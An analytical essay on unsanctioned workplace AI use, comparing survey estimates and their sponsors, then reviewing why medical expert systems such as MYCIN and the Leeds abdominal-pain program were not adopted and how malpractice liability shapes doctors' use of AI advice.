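Estimates of unsanctioned use run from 17% to over 90%. The lowest is for health workers and comes from a Wolters Kluwer survey; Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* gives the exact figure. The highest comes from *State of AI in Business 2025*, a report by the MIT research project NANDA that Lichtenberg (2025) describes in the Fortune magazine article *The ‘shadow AI economy’ is booming*. Nanji's *The Use of Unapproved AI Tools by Employees* summarizes a survey by the cybersecurity news site Cybernews. Lenovo announced its own results in *70% of Enterprise AI is Uncontrolled*.

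| Survey | Who answered | When | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolters Kluwer | 518 American health professionals, half of them administrators | December 2025 | People who had used an unauthorized AI tool | 17% |
| Lenovo | 6,000 full-time employees of large organizations in 12 countries | December 2025 to January 2026 | Workers using AI outside the governance of the IT department | 20% to 33% |
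| University of Melbourne and KPMG (Gillespie and colleagues) | Employees who use AI at work, in 47 countries | November 2024 to January 2025 | People who had ever "used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines" | 44% |
| Cybernews (Nanji) | 1,003 employed American adults | August 2025 | People who use AI tools for work that their employer has not approved | 59% |
| PagerDuty | Those who had used AI for work, out of 1,250 office workers in four countries | April 2026 | People who had used AI at work although they believed company policy did not allow it | 66% |
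| MIT NANDA (Lichtenberg) | 153 senior leaders, plus interviews at 52 organizations | 2025 | Companies whose employees regularly use personal AI tools for work | Over 90% |

NANDA's figure is so high mainly because it is a share of companies rather than people. A company counts even if only a few of its employees use a personal chatbot. If just 2% of employees do so, independently of one another, a company with 150 employees has a 95% chance (1 − 0.98^150) of having at least one such user. A result of over 90% is therefore compatible with almost any level of individual use.

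NANDA also found that only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription to a large language model. If employees used personal tools at 90% of companies, then at least half of all companies had personal use without an official subscription, as the argument from bypass predicts. At least 30% had both. The personal use in either group may have been approved, since a company can allow its staff to use their own accounts. According to Fortune's headline, most workers are hiding their use from IT. But if senior leaders reported this use in the survey, it was not hidden from everyone in charge.

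The surveys of individuals differ in what they count as unsanctioned. PagerDuty asked about tools that people believed were forbidden, and Cybernews about tools that the employer had not approved, which includes tools the employer never considered. PagerDuty's figure is higher, even though every forbidden tool is also unapproved, partly because it left out people who had never used AI for work. If 80% of its sample had used AI for work, for example, its 66% would be 53% of the full sample. PagerDuty also surveyed later than Cybernews and only at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million.

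In PagerDuty's survey, 48% of the people who had broken the rules also said they had faced formal consequences, such as a warning or disciplinary action. Combined with the 66% who had broken the rules, this would mean that nearly a third of all office workers who had used AI had faced such consequences. That is hard to believe at companies where 87% of employees say their leaders trust them to choose their own AI tools. Some respondents may have counted an email reminder as a warning. If the answers are accurate, though, employers were catching a large share of the people involved, and the use was not out of sight.

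Lenovo's range is the hardest to interpret. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* gives the wording as use "outside the influence and governance of the IT function", which few employees could judge. The range of one-fifth to one-third is close to two other results from the same survey, in which 22% of AI users had no AI tools from their employer and 31% had no training. If Lenovo derived the range from those answers, it measures a lack of employer-provided tools and training rather than unsanctioned use.

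The Melbourne figure of 44% includes people who had broken a rule only once. When Gillespie and colleagues asked AI users how often they had broken policies or guidelines, 56% said never, 13% rarely, and 31% sometimes or more often. If the question went to everyone who had ever used AI at work, about 23% of all employees broke the rules more than rarely. The question also misses some unsanctioned use, because people whose employer has no AI policy cannot break one, even if the employer doesn't know about or approve of what they do. Some of these people are covered by a separate question, to which 56% answered that they had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to.

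### Hidden use and known use

Hidden AI use and unsanctioned AI use only partly overlap. In the Melbourne survey, 61% of AI users had at some point avoided revealing that they had used AI in their work. Some of them were surely using approved tools but did not want a colleague or client to think less of the result.

PagerDuty asked people who used AI for work why they would hide it. A third said they would do so to avoid scrutiny from managers or leadership, and 30% because of restrictive policies or to avoid judgement from coworkers. Another 29% said they would not hide it. Approving a tool sooner removes restrictive policies as a reason, but it does little for an employee who fears that the boss will think the work was too easy.

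In the Cybernews survey, 57% said that their direct manager knew about and supported their use of unapproved tools. If that is a share of the people who used such tools, about a quarter of all respondents used them without a manager's support. Executives and senior managers were the most likely to use unapproved tools themselves. In many workplaces, then, managers know about unapproved use that the IT department doesn't. This is better than nobody knowing, because a manager can tell an employee to check an answer or leave out a customer's name. But the manager usually can't test the tool and may never tell anyone who can.

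### Sponsors and headlines

Companies that sell a remedy sponsored most of these surveys. Lenovo's announcement of its survey goes on to promote a managed security service for companies' devices. Wolters Kluwer sells AI tools for health care. *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026), a post on PagerDuty's blog, advises executives to redirect their employees' energy into "proven platforms that offer governance and automation at scale". KPMG, a consulting firm, helped pay for the Melbourne survey, but the university's researchers designed it, ran it independently and published their methods.

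A sponsor's interest probably affects which number reaches the headline, and how it is worded, more than it affects the survey answers. Lenovo's title describes 70% of enterprise AI as "uncontrolled", but the text reports that more than 70% of employees use AI every week and that at most a third of them do so beyond the IT department's oversight. Janke describes PagerDuty's 66% as a share of office professionals in one place and as a share of workers who have used AI in another. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* reports the figure as two-thirds of office workers "secretly using banned AI tools". The use was hardly secret, since more than half of the rule-breakers in PagerDuty's survey had received informal feedback about it.

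The Melbourne survey deserves the most weight for employees in general. It is by far the largest, it matched its national samples to the population by age, gender and region, and it separated rare from frequent behaviour. It suggests that between a quarter and a third of employees had broken their employer's rules on AI at least occasionally, and the researchers think people may have underreported this. Its main weakness is that its data are almost two years old. Since then, AI use has grown, which would tend to raise that share, but so has the supply of approved tools, which would tend to lower it. The Cybernews survey is useful for its question about managers, and NANDA's for its comparison of subscriptions with personal use. Neither Lenovo's range nor the "over 90%" figure is a good estimate of how many people use AI without approval.

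### Health workers, lawyers and civil servants

The evidence is thinner for the professions where delay is longest. Wolters Kluwer's 17% comes from 518 people, so the margin of error would be about three percentage points even if the sample were perfectly random. The rate was 15% among doctors and other providers and 19% among administrators, a difference that could easily be chance. The survey also found that 40% had encountered an unauthorized tool in their organization, but this is weak evidence of how many people use such tools, since one user can have many colleagues. Fierce Healthcare's headline figure of 57% appears to be the sum of the 40% and the 17%, which is correct only if nobody was in both groups.

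The most worrying result is that one in ten had used an unauthorized tool for direct patient care. One in ten of all respondents would be about 52 people, but only about 39 of the 259 providers (15%) reported using an unauthorized tool at all. Either at least a dozen administrators counted something they did as direct patient care, or the one in ten is a share of a smaller group. The self-reported rate among clinicians could therefore be anywhere from a few percent to 15%.

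Clinicians' own reports of unauthorized AI use are more likely to understate it than to overstate it. Admitting to it may mean admitting to a breach of patient privacy, which is a bigger risk than an office worker takes. Clinicians also can't report unauthorized use if they don't know that a tool is unauthorized, and only 29% of the providers said they were aware of their organization's main AI policies.

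In independent research by Gillespie and colleagues, health workers, civil servants and transport workers were the least likely to use AI at work, at 43% to 47%. After accounting for how often people used AI, the researchers found no difference between industries in careless or inappropriate use. A nurse or civil servant who uses AI every day is therefore probably about as likely to misuse it as a bank employee who does the same. The samples for individual industries were not representative, so this is a broad tendency at best.

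Surveys of lawyers mostly don't measure unapproved use. The Law Gazette cites research by the LawtechUK initiative in which 82% of British lawyers were using AI tools or planning to, and 78% of large firms were already implementing them. Neither figure separates approved from unapproved use, or use from intention. LexisNexis' *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), which surveyed 1,400 professionals in more than 20 countries, says that employees are not waiting for approved tools. But its most prominent figure, 82%, is the share who are open to the benefits of AI, and a lawyer can be open to them while still waiting for the firm to approve a tool.

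Even the low figure for hospitals matters to the case for delay. Suppose five hospitals try out a tool while 495 wait. If 15% of the clinicians at the waiting hospitals use an unapproved chatbot as often as everyone at the five uses the approved tool, their use will equal that of 74 hospitals, about fifteen times the use in the official trials. This is an upper estimate, because the 15% includes people who tried a tool once. These clinicians would also use several chatbots, so a fault in any one of them would reach fewer patients. But the waiting hospitals do not know about this use, so they cannot record what goes wrong and compare notes as the five can.

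## Expert systems that outperformed doctors and were not adopted

Some people think the main harm from a hospital's delay in adopting AI is that its patients miss out on better care. They think this harm is easy to ignore because nobody can identify the patients who would have benefited. By contrast, people who defend delay and people who blame it for unsanctioned use both worry about harm from AI that is in use.

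*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reported on a program from Leeds that helped junior doctors in eight English centres diagnose acute abdominal pain. It estimated that the National Health Service would save resources worth more than £20 million a year if it achieved the same results nationally, and recommended wider use. Three years later, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Sutton, 1989) described computer diagnosis of abdominal pain as "little used".

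The American program MYCIN was used even less. Experts rated its antibiotic choices above those of specialists, but no hospital ever used it for routine care. If the main harm of slow adoption is that patients miss out on good treatment, one would expect to see that harm in these two cases.

### How MYCIN chose antibiotics

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on blood infections and, later, meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Doctors often have to treat meningitis before the laboratory has identified the organism, so they need to choose drugs that cover the likely causes without prescribing more than necessary.

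MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies knowledge collected from specialists, in this case stored as if-then rules. It worked backwards from its goal. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, give the first rule roughly as: if there is an organism that needs treatment, then find the best treatment. To check the "if" part, MYCIN looked for other rules that could settle it, then for rules that could settle their "if" parts, until it reached a fact that only the doctor could supply, such as the patient's age, and asked the doctor for it.

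Most findings suggest a cause without proving it, so MYCIN kept a score for each conclusion and accepted those that passed a threshold. It had 120 organisms on its list, but a patient would rarely have more than half a dozen that scored high enough to need treating, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of a 1984 book on MYCIN edited by Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe. MYCIN then picked drugs that would work against the likely organisms, taking into account the patient's allergies, age and other conditions.

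Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital. A physician who did not know MYCIN's rules for meningitis chose the cases from old records. The researchers gave a written summary of each case to MYCIN and to eight people at Stanford: five specialists in infectious diseases, a fellow in the same field, a resident and a medical student. The eight people could consult any book and take as long as they liked. The researchers counted the county hospital, using the treatment it had actually given, as a ninth human prescriber.

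Eight outside experts on meningitis then judged the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer program. They rated each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. With eight experts and ten cases, each prescriber received 80 ratings.

| Prescriber | Ratings of equivalent or acceptable | Cases acceptable to most experts | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
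|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Five specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| County hospital | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was only two ratings out of 80. The county hospital's doctors satisfied most of the experts as often as MYCIN did, but in six of the ten cases they gave two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough. The clearest difference came in a case of tuberculous meningitis, where five of the nine human prescribers chose drugs that do not work against tuberculosis, or no drugs at all. MYCIN's prescription covered tuberculosis, because a rare disease stays in a program's rules once someone has added it.

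Even MYCIN reached only 65%, partly because the experts disagreed with each other. In one case they split four to four over whether penicillin alone was enough, so MYCIN's prescription of penicillin fell one vote short of a majority.

The evaluation covered only ten cases, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers. It suggests that MYCIN was about as good as a Stanford specialist at this task when working from written cases. That would still have been valuable in a hospital without such a specialist, and Yu and colleagues called for further studies in a clinical setting.

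### Why MYCIN never reached a ward

Nobody carried out those studies on a ward. MYCIN's builders had stopped active work on it in late 1978, before the evaluation appeared.

The builders did not include liability among their reasons for stopping, which they gave in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the 1984 book. Fear of lawsuits is nonetheless a common explanation for why the program was not adopted, since nobody could say who would be liable if its advice harmed a patient. Yu and colleagues counted the legal implications among the questions still open.

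Some of the reasons concerned the project itself. Two colleagues, one of them Yu, were leaving Stanford just when the program needed rules for other kinds of infection. It was hard to get money to add rules to a program that was already large and competent. The team had also found flaws in MYCIN's design and preferred to work on them in a new system. The builders thought they could have overcome these problems, because MYCIN was ready for a clinical test. They gave up mainly because they were sure doctors would not use it.

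Studies had found that physicians often chose antibiotics badly, but most physicians were satisfied with their own choices and felt no need for advice. A doctor who did want advice from MYCIN had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. MYCIN ran on a research computer that slowed down when busy, and a consultation could take half an hour or even an hour.

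MYCIN's builders had some reason to prefer this account, because it places the problem in the terminal rather than in the program's medical advice. It is also a prediction, since they never tried MYCIN on a ward. Liability might have become an obstacle if a hospital had considered installing the program, but the project ended before that. MYCIN is therefore poor evidence that lawsuits or cautious hospitals keep good systems from patients.

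The group's next program, ONCOCIN, supports their account. It advised on chemotherapy for cancer patients in experimental treatment plans. Doctors spent five to seven minutes entering the patient's details on a screen that looked like the paper form they would otherwise have filled in, while the program worked out its recommendation. They needed only half an hour of training. Stanford's cancer clinic had ONCOCIN in limited use by May 1981, less than two years after the team began designing it. The clinic's doctors were presumably as exposed to lawsuits as anyone who might have used MYCIN.

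MYCIN would also have needed maintenance. Within five years of the end of active work on it, new antibiotics that its rules did not cover had changed the treatment of several common infections. A hospital that installed the program in 1979 and never updated it would soon have been giving its doctors outdated advice. Patients therefore missed the benefit of a few years of good advice at most, unless somebody would have kept paying to update the rules.

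### The Leeds program and Bayes's theorem

If surgeons delay operating on a patient with sudden abdominal pain, an inflamed appendix may burst, but if they operate, they may find nothing that needed surgery (a "negative laparotomy"). The choice is hard because many of these patients have nothing that surgery could fix. Of 304 such patients whom surgeons at the General Infirmary in Leeds saw in 1971, 149 had "non-specific" pain, mostly with no apparent cause, and 85 had appendicitis.

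F. T. de Dombal and colleagues at the University of Leeds wrote a program to tell these two conditions and five others apart. It used Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence comes in. In its simplest form, the calculation for each disease is

P(disease | findings) ∝ P(disease) × P(finding 1 | disease) × P(finding 2 | disease) × …

The first term on the right is how common the disease is among such patients, and each other term is how often a finding occurs in people who have that disease. Scaling the results to add up to 100% gives a probability for each disease on the list.

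Among only the 85 patients with appendicitis and the 149 with non-specific pain, the chance that a patient has appendicitis is 36% before examination. If a certain sign occurs in 60% of people with appendicitis and 10% of the others, about 51 patients with appendicitis and 15 without will have it, so the chance for a patient with the sign is 77%. A second sign, present in 70% of people with appendicitis and 20% of the others, would raise it to 92%. Combining signs in this way is strictly correct only if they occur independently among people with the same disease, and in practice they often do not.

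In a 1999 commentary, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, Hasman praises the care the Leeds team took with its data. The team counted how often findings occurred in real patients, because the program did significantly worse when clinicians estimated the frequencies. The team also left out signs that doctors interpreted too differently.

In the first trial, published in 1972, the researchers entered into the program what a registrar (a surgeon still in training) had found on first examining each of the 304 patients, and did not show the doctors its answers. The program was right about 279 patients, or 91.8%. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right about 242, or 79.6%, despite often seeing the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer. The senior doctors diagnosed appendicitis in 27 patients who had only non-specific pain, while the program did so in six.

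The program needed a doctor to examine the patient and describe the signs correctly, so it did only part of a doctor's job. But it made better diagnoses than doctors did from the same observations.

### Better results, then worse again

In 1974, de Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported in the *British Medical Journal* on a series of 552 patients in which the program was right 91.5% of the time and the senior clinicians 81.2%. The doctors also improved during the trial. The share of inflamed appendices that burst before the operation fell from 36% to 4%, and negative laparotomies became much rarer. After the trial closed in August 1972, both rates moved back towards their earlier levels.

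This reversal is some of the best evidence that the trial did patients good. If doctors had already been getting better at treating abdominal pain, they would not have got worse when the researchers left. But it is weaker evidence that the computer itself helped. De Dombal and colleagues themselves suggested that clinicians had benefited from constant feedback and from having to describe patients precisely enough for a machine. The clinicians also knew that somebody was checking their work until the trial ended.

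Adams and colleagues tried to separate these influences in a trial covering 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors. By then the program ran on desktop computers such as the Apple IIe and compared each new patient with 6,000 earlier ones from 13 countries. The researchers recorded results at seven of the eight centres for a baseline period, and at all eight after the program arrived.

| Measure | Before | With the program |
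|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Appendix burst before operation (patients with appendicitis) | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Serious management errors | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The fall in deaths could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Deaths linked to a serious management error, such as delaying necessary surgery by a day, fell from 0.17% to 0.04% of patients, or from about seven deaths among 4,075 patients to about five among 12,662. That fall is only just statistically significant. The fall in burst appendices is more convincing because it is large and the outcome matters to patients.

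A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the program's effect from the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. Adams and colleagues argued that they could not sensibly assign patients at random, because the program was meant to educate the doctor, who would carry what they learned from one patient to the next. They checked that the mix and flow of patients had stayed the same, and in four hospitals they staggered the changes to correct for the effect of being watched. These precautions were sensible but cannot rule out every other cause.

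In those four hospitals, the researchers gave different groups of doctors different parts of the package. Doctors who only filled in a structured form, which prompted them to ask the right questions and record the answers, improved from 45.7% correct to 56.7%. Doctors who were also encouraged to use a computer reached 64.8%, so more than half of the combined gain came with the forms alone. When doctors also received feedback on their own past diagnoses, they averaged at least 68% in every hospital.

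A hospital could have gained that part of the benefit from a checklist, paying only for the paper. The computer also helped, but these patients were missing out partly because hospitals were slow to adopt a checklist.

### Accuracy away from Leeds

The program itself did worse in the larger trial. The diagnosis it rated most probable was correct in 68.2% of the cases doctors entered, compared with 91.8% in 1971. The 68.2% figure excludes cases that doctors thought too obvious to enter, but including them would have raised it only to a little over 70%.

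Independent results were worse still. In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, Sutton (1989) tested the Leeds type of program on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals and found it right 48% to 59% of the time. An amended version was right 56% to 62% of the time, and the doctors were right 65% of the time. Sutton concluded that programs based on Bayes's theorem had "no useful role" in diagnosing abdominal pain.

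| Setting | Cases | Program correct | Doctors correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, 1971 | 304 | 91.8% | 79.6% (most senior) |
| Leeds, up to August 1972 | 552 | 91.5% | 81.2% (most senior) |
| Eight English centres | 5,739 run through the computer | 68.2% | 45.6% (first doctor, before the program) |
| Three Scottish hospitals | 6,962 | 48% to 59% | 65% |

The doctors' column mixes different levels of experience, so it is weak evidence of which hospitals had better doctors. The program did poorly in Scotland partly because the version Sutton tested did not recognise gynaecological or urological causes of pain. Still, the program's advantage over doctors depended heavily on where it was used and whom it was helping.

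Hasman explains why the program was less accurate in other hospitals. Hospitals receive different patients, depending on who refers them, so a disease that is common in one may be rare in another. In the two-sign example above, the probability of appendicitis is 92% only if there are 85 patients with appendicitis for every 149 with non-specific pain. In a hospital with one for every ten, the same two signs give a probability of 68%. Doctors in different places also meant different things by the same medical terms, which Hasman thought could make the program dangerous. Another hospital could get the full benefit only after a lot of extra work, such as training the clinicians.

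A hospital that had read only the 1972 results would have expected far too much of the program. It would have done best to try the program on its own patients first. The Epic sepsis model needed the same local testing decades later.

### Seven districts in the North West

In 1987, seven district health authorities in England's North Western Region introduced the Leeds program on a trial basis, but after twelve months only two were still using it in routine care. In *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, Clyma and Lancaster (1993) interviewed the people involved, including each district's chief executive, the consultant in charge of the system and clerical staff. They found that the program failed mainly because consultants did not support it, junior doctors disliked it, and there was too little clerical help.

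There were already signs of the last of these in the 1986 trial. Where the researchers encouraged doctors to use the computer, the doctors ran it themselves in only 44.5% of possible cases, and research assistants ran it in another 29.6%. Afterwards, almost all the doctors who answered a survey said the system should be more widely available, though 30% complained that it took too much time when they were busy. The program needed somebody else to do much of the typing, so it was likely to fall into disuse in a district that did not pay for that person.

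According to Hasman, the desktop version took a doctor about five minutes per patient, so using it for all 15 to 20 patients seen in a day would have taken 75 to 100 minutes. Clinicians were also usually sure of their diagnosis already. Hasman cites a study of a different program, for treating fractures, in which trainee doctors were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses but right less than 60% of the time. Such overconfidence explains why few doctors would consult a program like this even though they needed it.

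More trials might not have increased adoption much. *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues) reports finding 32 studies of such tools. *Decision tools in health care* (Liu, Wyatt and Altman, 2006) notes that trials and systematic reviews alone are rarely enough to bring a technology into clinical use, and that many computer decision support systems are never used clinically.

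### Whether the programs were good enough

In 1987, Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits, a physician and two computer scientists, gave a simpler reason for the lack of adoption, arguing that AI programs were not yet reliable enough to act as consultants across a wide range of medical problems. If so, doctors who ignored the programs showed good judgment.

One objection to systems like MYCIN was that rules look independent but affect each other. Whoever writes a new rule has to foresee how it will interact with all the existing ones. With 100 rules there are 4,950 pairs, and with 1,000 there are almost half a million. As a program grew to cover more of medicine, new rules interfered with old ones in ways its builders had not expected and could not easily fix. The rules also captured what experts did but not why, so the program had no deeper model of disease to fall back on.

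Another family of programs compared the patient's findings with a stored profile of each disease. Schwartz and colleagues found that these programs were impressive in many cases but failed when a disease looked unusual, changed over time or occurred alongside another. The programs also could not explain their conclusions, so Schwartz and colleagues thought it unreasonable to expect a physician to rely on them.

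Rule-based programs had meanwhile succeeded outside medicine, for example in finding faults in telephone lines. Schwartz and colleagues pointed out that those tasks were narrower and that a missed telephone fault is easier to tolerate than a missed diagnosis in a seriously ill patient.

This is a strong case against using the programs as general consultants, as many people had hoped to, but a weaker one against a program that does one narrow job. Schwartz and colleagues made an exception for some narrow uses, such as interpreting lung-function tests. MYCIN's test covered a single disease, and it could explain its advice using its rules. The Leeds program covered seven conditions, and its results got worse when people tried to extend it. Hospitals therefore showed good judgment in not handing diagnosis in general to computers, but that does not explain why they left the diagnosis of appendicitis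 to an unaided junior doctor who was wrong more than half the time.

### What patients lost

The Leeds figures allow a rough estimate of the harm done by delay. In the 1986 trial, each centre treated about 100 patients with appendicitis a year. Appendices burst in 23.7% of these patients before the program arrived and in 11.5% afterwards. If the whole package caused all of this fall, a typical hospital without it had about 12 extra burst appendices a year, or 60 over five years.

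Defenders of delay have to count that harm, but it is an upper estimate of how much patients lost by not having the computer. If burst appendices followed the same pattern as diagnoses, a paper form would have prevented more than half of them. The estimate also assumes that a hospital would have kept the program running as the researchers did. If the North Western Region was typical, two hospitals in seven would have done so after the first year, which makes the expected harm from never starting correspondingly smaller.

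In general, the benefit lost by waiting is the difference between outcomes without the system and the outcomes hospitals would have had after adopting it, which are often worse than those in a trial. People who multiply a trial result by the number of hospitals, as Adams and colleagues did to estimate the health service's savings, assume that every hospital can repeat it. Adams and colleagues did warn that freed beds might go unused.

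The harm done by the delay also depends on when the delay is counted from. For the Leeds program, absorption lag began in 1972 if it starts when a program outscores doctors, or in 1986 if it starts when patients at several hospitals have better results. Shortly after that, the Scottish results cast doubt on the program. Hospitals that hesitated in the 1970s were waiting for evidence they did not yet have. Those that did nothing after 1986 had less of an excuse, at least for not adopting the forms.

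### When doctors could not go around the hospital

When hospitals delayed adopting an expert system in the 1970s and 1980s, nobody there used it. MYCIN ran on a research computer at Stanford. The Leeds program eventually fitted on a desktop machine, but that cost £2,500, and a doctor also needed the software, the forms, the patient database and preferably an assistant. Even a keen junior doctor could hardly have arranged all this privately. The program therefore neither helped nor harmed patients in hospitals that had not adopted it.

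In the North Western Region, the health authorities provided a program that doctors did not want. Now, by contrast, many clinicians use a chatbot before their hospital has decided whether to adopt it. In 1999 Hasman concluded that doctors would use programs like the Leeds one on a large scale only once the programs were part of the patient record system. That was reasonable at the time, but many American clinicians have since taken up OpenEvidence without waiting for it to be connected to patient records.

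The obstacles that stopped MYCIN are therefore a poor guide to whether doctors will use AI today. Doctors can now ask a chatbot a question in ordinary words on a phone, without finding a terminal or answering a long list of questions in a fixed order. Those who do so without approval still have to copy in the patient's details by hand, which is inconvenient and creates the risk to privacy. A hospital can remove the inconvenience by connecting an approved tool to its records, which MYCIN's builders could not do.

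Other lessons carry over better. A system that scores well in one hospital may not do so in another, and medical knowledge still goes out of date. Somebody has to keep checking for both problems, which a doctor using a private chatbot can't do.

Clinicians' private use of chatbots also reduces any benefit that patients lose when a hospital delays adoption. If 15% of the hospital's clinicians already use a chatbot, their patients already get some of any benefit it provides, along with its errors. Only the patients of the other 85% miss out entirely. Critics of delay can object to both lost benefits and unsanctioned use, but the more unsanctioned use they assume, the smaller the loss of benefits.

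Doctors who use chatbots on their own do not get all the benefits of diagnostic software, because some require an institution. In the Leeds trials, researchers followed patients until they left hospital or died, and told some of the doctors how their diagnoses had turned out. A hospital can organise this follow-up and feedback, and it can run a check on every patient, including those whose doctor feels certain. A doctor who uses a chatbot only when in doubt will not use it for cases where they are confident but wrong.

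## How liability restrains institutions and individuals

Hospitals and their lawyers worry about who will pay if an AI system contributes to a patient's injury. If the same worry deters doctors from using AI on their phones, liability slows both approved and unapproved use. If it mostly deters hospitals from adopting AI, liability reduces supervised use but does little to reduce unsupervised use.

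### Negligence and the standard of care

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice usually has to prove negligence, which means showing that the doctor owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. A doctor breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, the conduct a court expects of a competent professional. For a cancer specialist, that is roughly what other competent cancer specialists would have done with the same resources.

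In the United States, jurors hear medical experts hired by each side, then decide whether the doctor met the standard of care. German courts usually appoint an independent expert, whose opinion often decides the case. The standard has traditionally depended on custom, so a doctor who does what colleagues do is fairly safe from liability even if the treatment fails. Some American states now judge doctors by what a "reasonable physician" would do, which gives jurors more room to find a common practice negligent.

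### Standard and unusual advice

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) worked out what these rules mean for a doctor who receives advice from an AI system. Suppose the system recommends a dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. There are eight possible cases, because the dose may be standard or unusual, the advice may be right or wrong for this patient, and the doctor may follow or reject it.

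| AI recommends | Advice is | Doctor | Patient receives | Result | Doctor probably liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Right | Follows | Standard dose | No harm | No |
| Standard dose | Right | Rejects | Unusual dose | Harm | Yes |
| Standard dose | Wrong | Follows | Standard dose | Harm | No |
| Standard dose | Wrong | Rejects | Unusual dose | No harm | No |
| Unusual dose | Right | Follows | Unusual dose | No harm | No |
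| Unusual dose | Right | Rejects | Standard dose | Harm | No |
| Unusual dose | Wrong | Follows | Unusual dose | Harm | Yes |
| Unusual dose | Wrong | Rejects | Standard dose | No harm | No |

A doctor is probably liable only if an unusual dose harms the patient, whatever the AI recommended. A patient harmed by the standard dose will probably lose their case, even if the AI had correctly advised against that dose.

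Liability gives doctors a reason to ignore good advice from AI. Suppose the standard dose harms 20 of every 100 patients, while the doses an AI system recommends harm only 10 but are all unusual. A doctor who follows the AI may be liable to all 10 patients harmed, while one who always gives the standard dose is probably not liable to any of the 20.

A doctor's safest legal course is therefore to follow AI when it confirms usual practice and ignore it otherwise. Sara Gerke, who analysed these cases with two others, told Medical Economics (2025) that for now AI is safest as "a confirmatory tool rather than a replacement for judgment". This use has some value, because AI can alert a doctor who is about to depart from good practice by mistake. But a hospital gets much less for its money if its doctors ignore the system whenever it disagrees with usual practice.

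The table applies whether or not the hospital approved the AI system. If the analysis is right, liability discourages a doctor from acting on unusual advice from an unapproved AI system on a phone just as much as from an approved tool. But no court had yet ruled on such a case, so Price and colleagues were predicting how courts would apply general principles.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

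Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested the prediction on a representative sample of American adults. Each participant read one version of the chemotherapy case. The AI recommended either the standard 900 mg or an unusual 4,500 mg, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was always harmed. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. About 2,000 people finished the survey in March 2020, and the researchers analysed the 1,356 who had understood the case and met their other criteria.

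In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, who stood in for the experts that German courts appoint. Higher ratings suggest a lower risk of liability.

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
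|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

American adults rated doctors who gave the standard dose lower if the doctors had rejected an AI's unusual advice than if the AI had recommended that dose. If only custom mattered, the two ratings would have been the same. Doctors who rejected unusual advice were rated no higher than those who accepted it in any of the four groups. Jurors may therefore be friendlier to AI than the law's traditional deference to custom suggests.

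The effect is less certain than it appeared in the first experiment. Among American adults, the gap between the best and worst ratings shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71. The researchers also excluded a third of the people who finished the first survey, mostly for misunderstanding the case, whereas real jurors who misunderstand a case still vote.

Both experiments also described an AI system that the hospital used routinely. Jurors who forgive a doctor for trusting the hospital's own system might not forgive one for trusting a chatbot on a phone. If so, approval protects doctors, and liability gives them a reason to prefer approved tools. Both teams point out that their results do not show whether hospitals should adopt or avoid such tools, because neither experiment included a doctor working without AI.

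In an experiment published in NEJM AI in June 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists who had missed something on a scan. In the case of a missed brain bleed, just over 56% sided with the patient when the description didn't mention AI, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Half did when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it.

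When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often its "all clear" results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient over the radiologist from half to a third. Bernstein thinks people assume that AI is nearly perfect until told otherwise.

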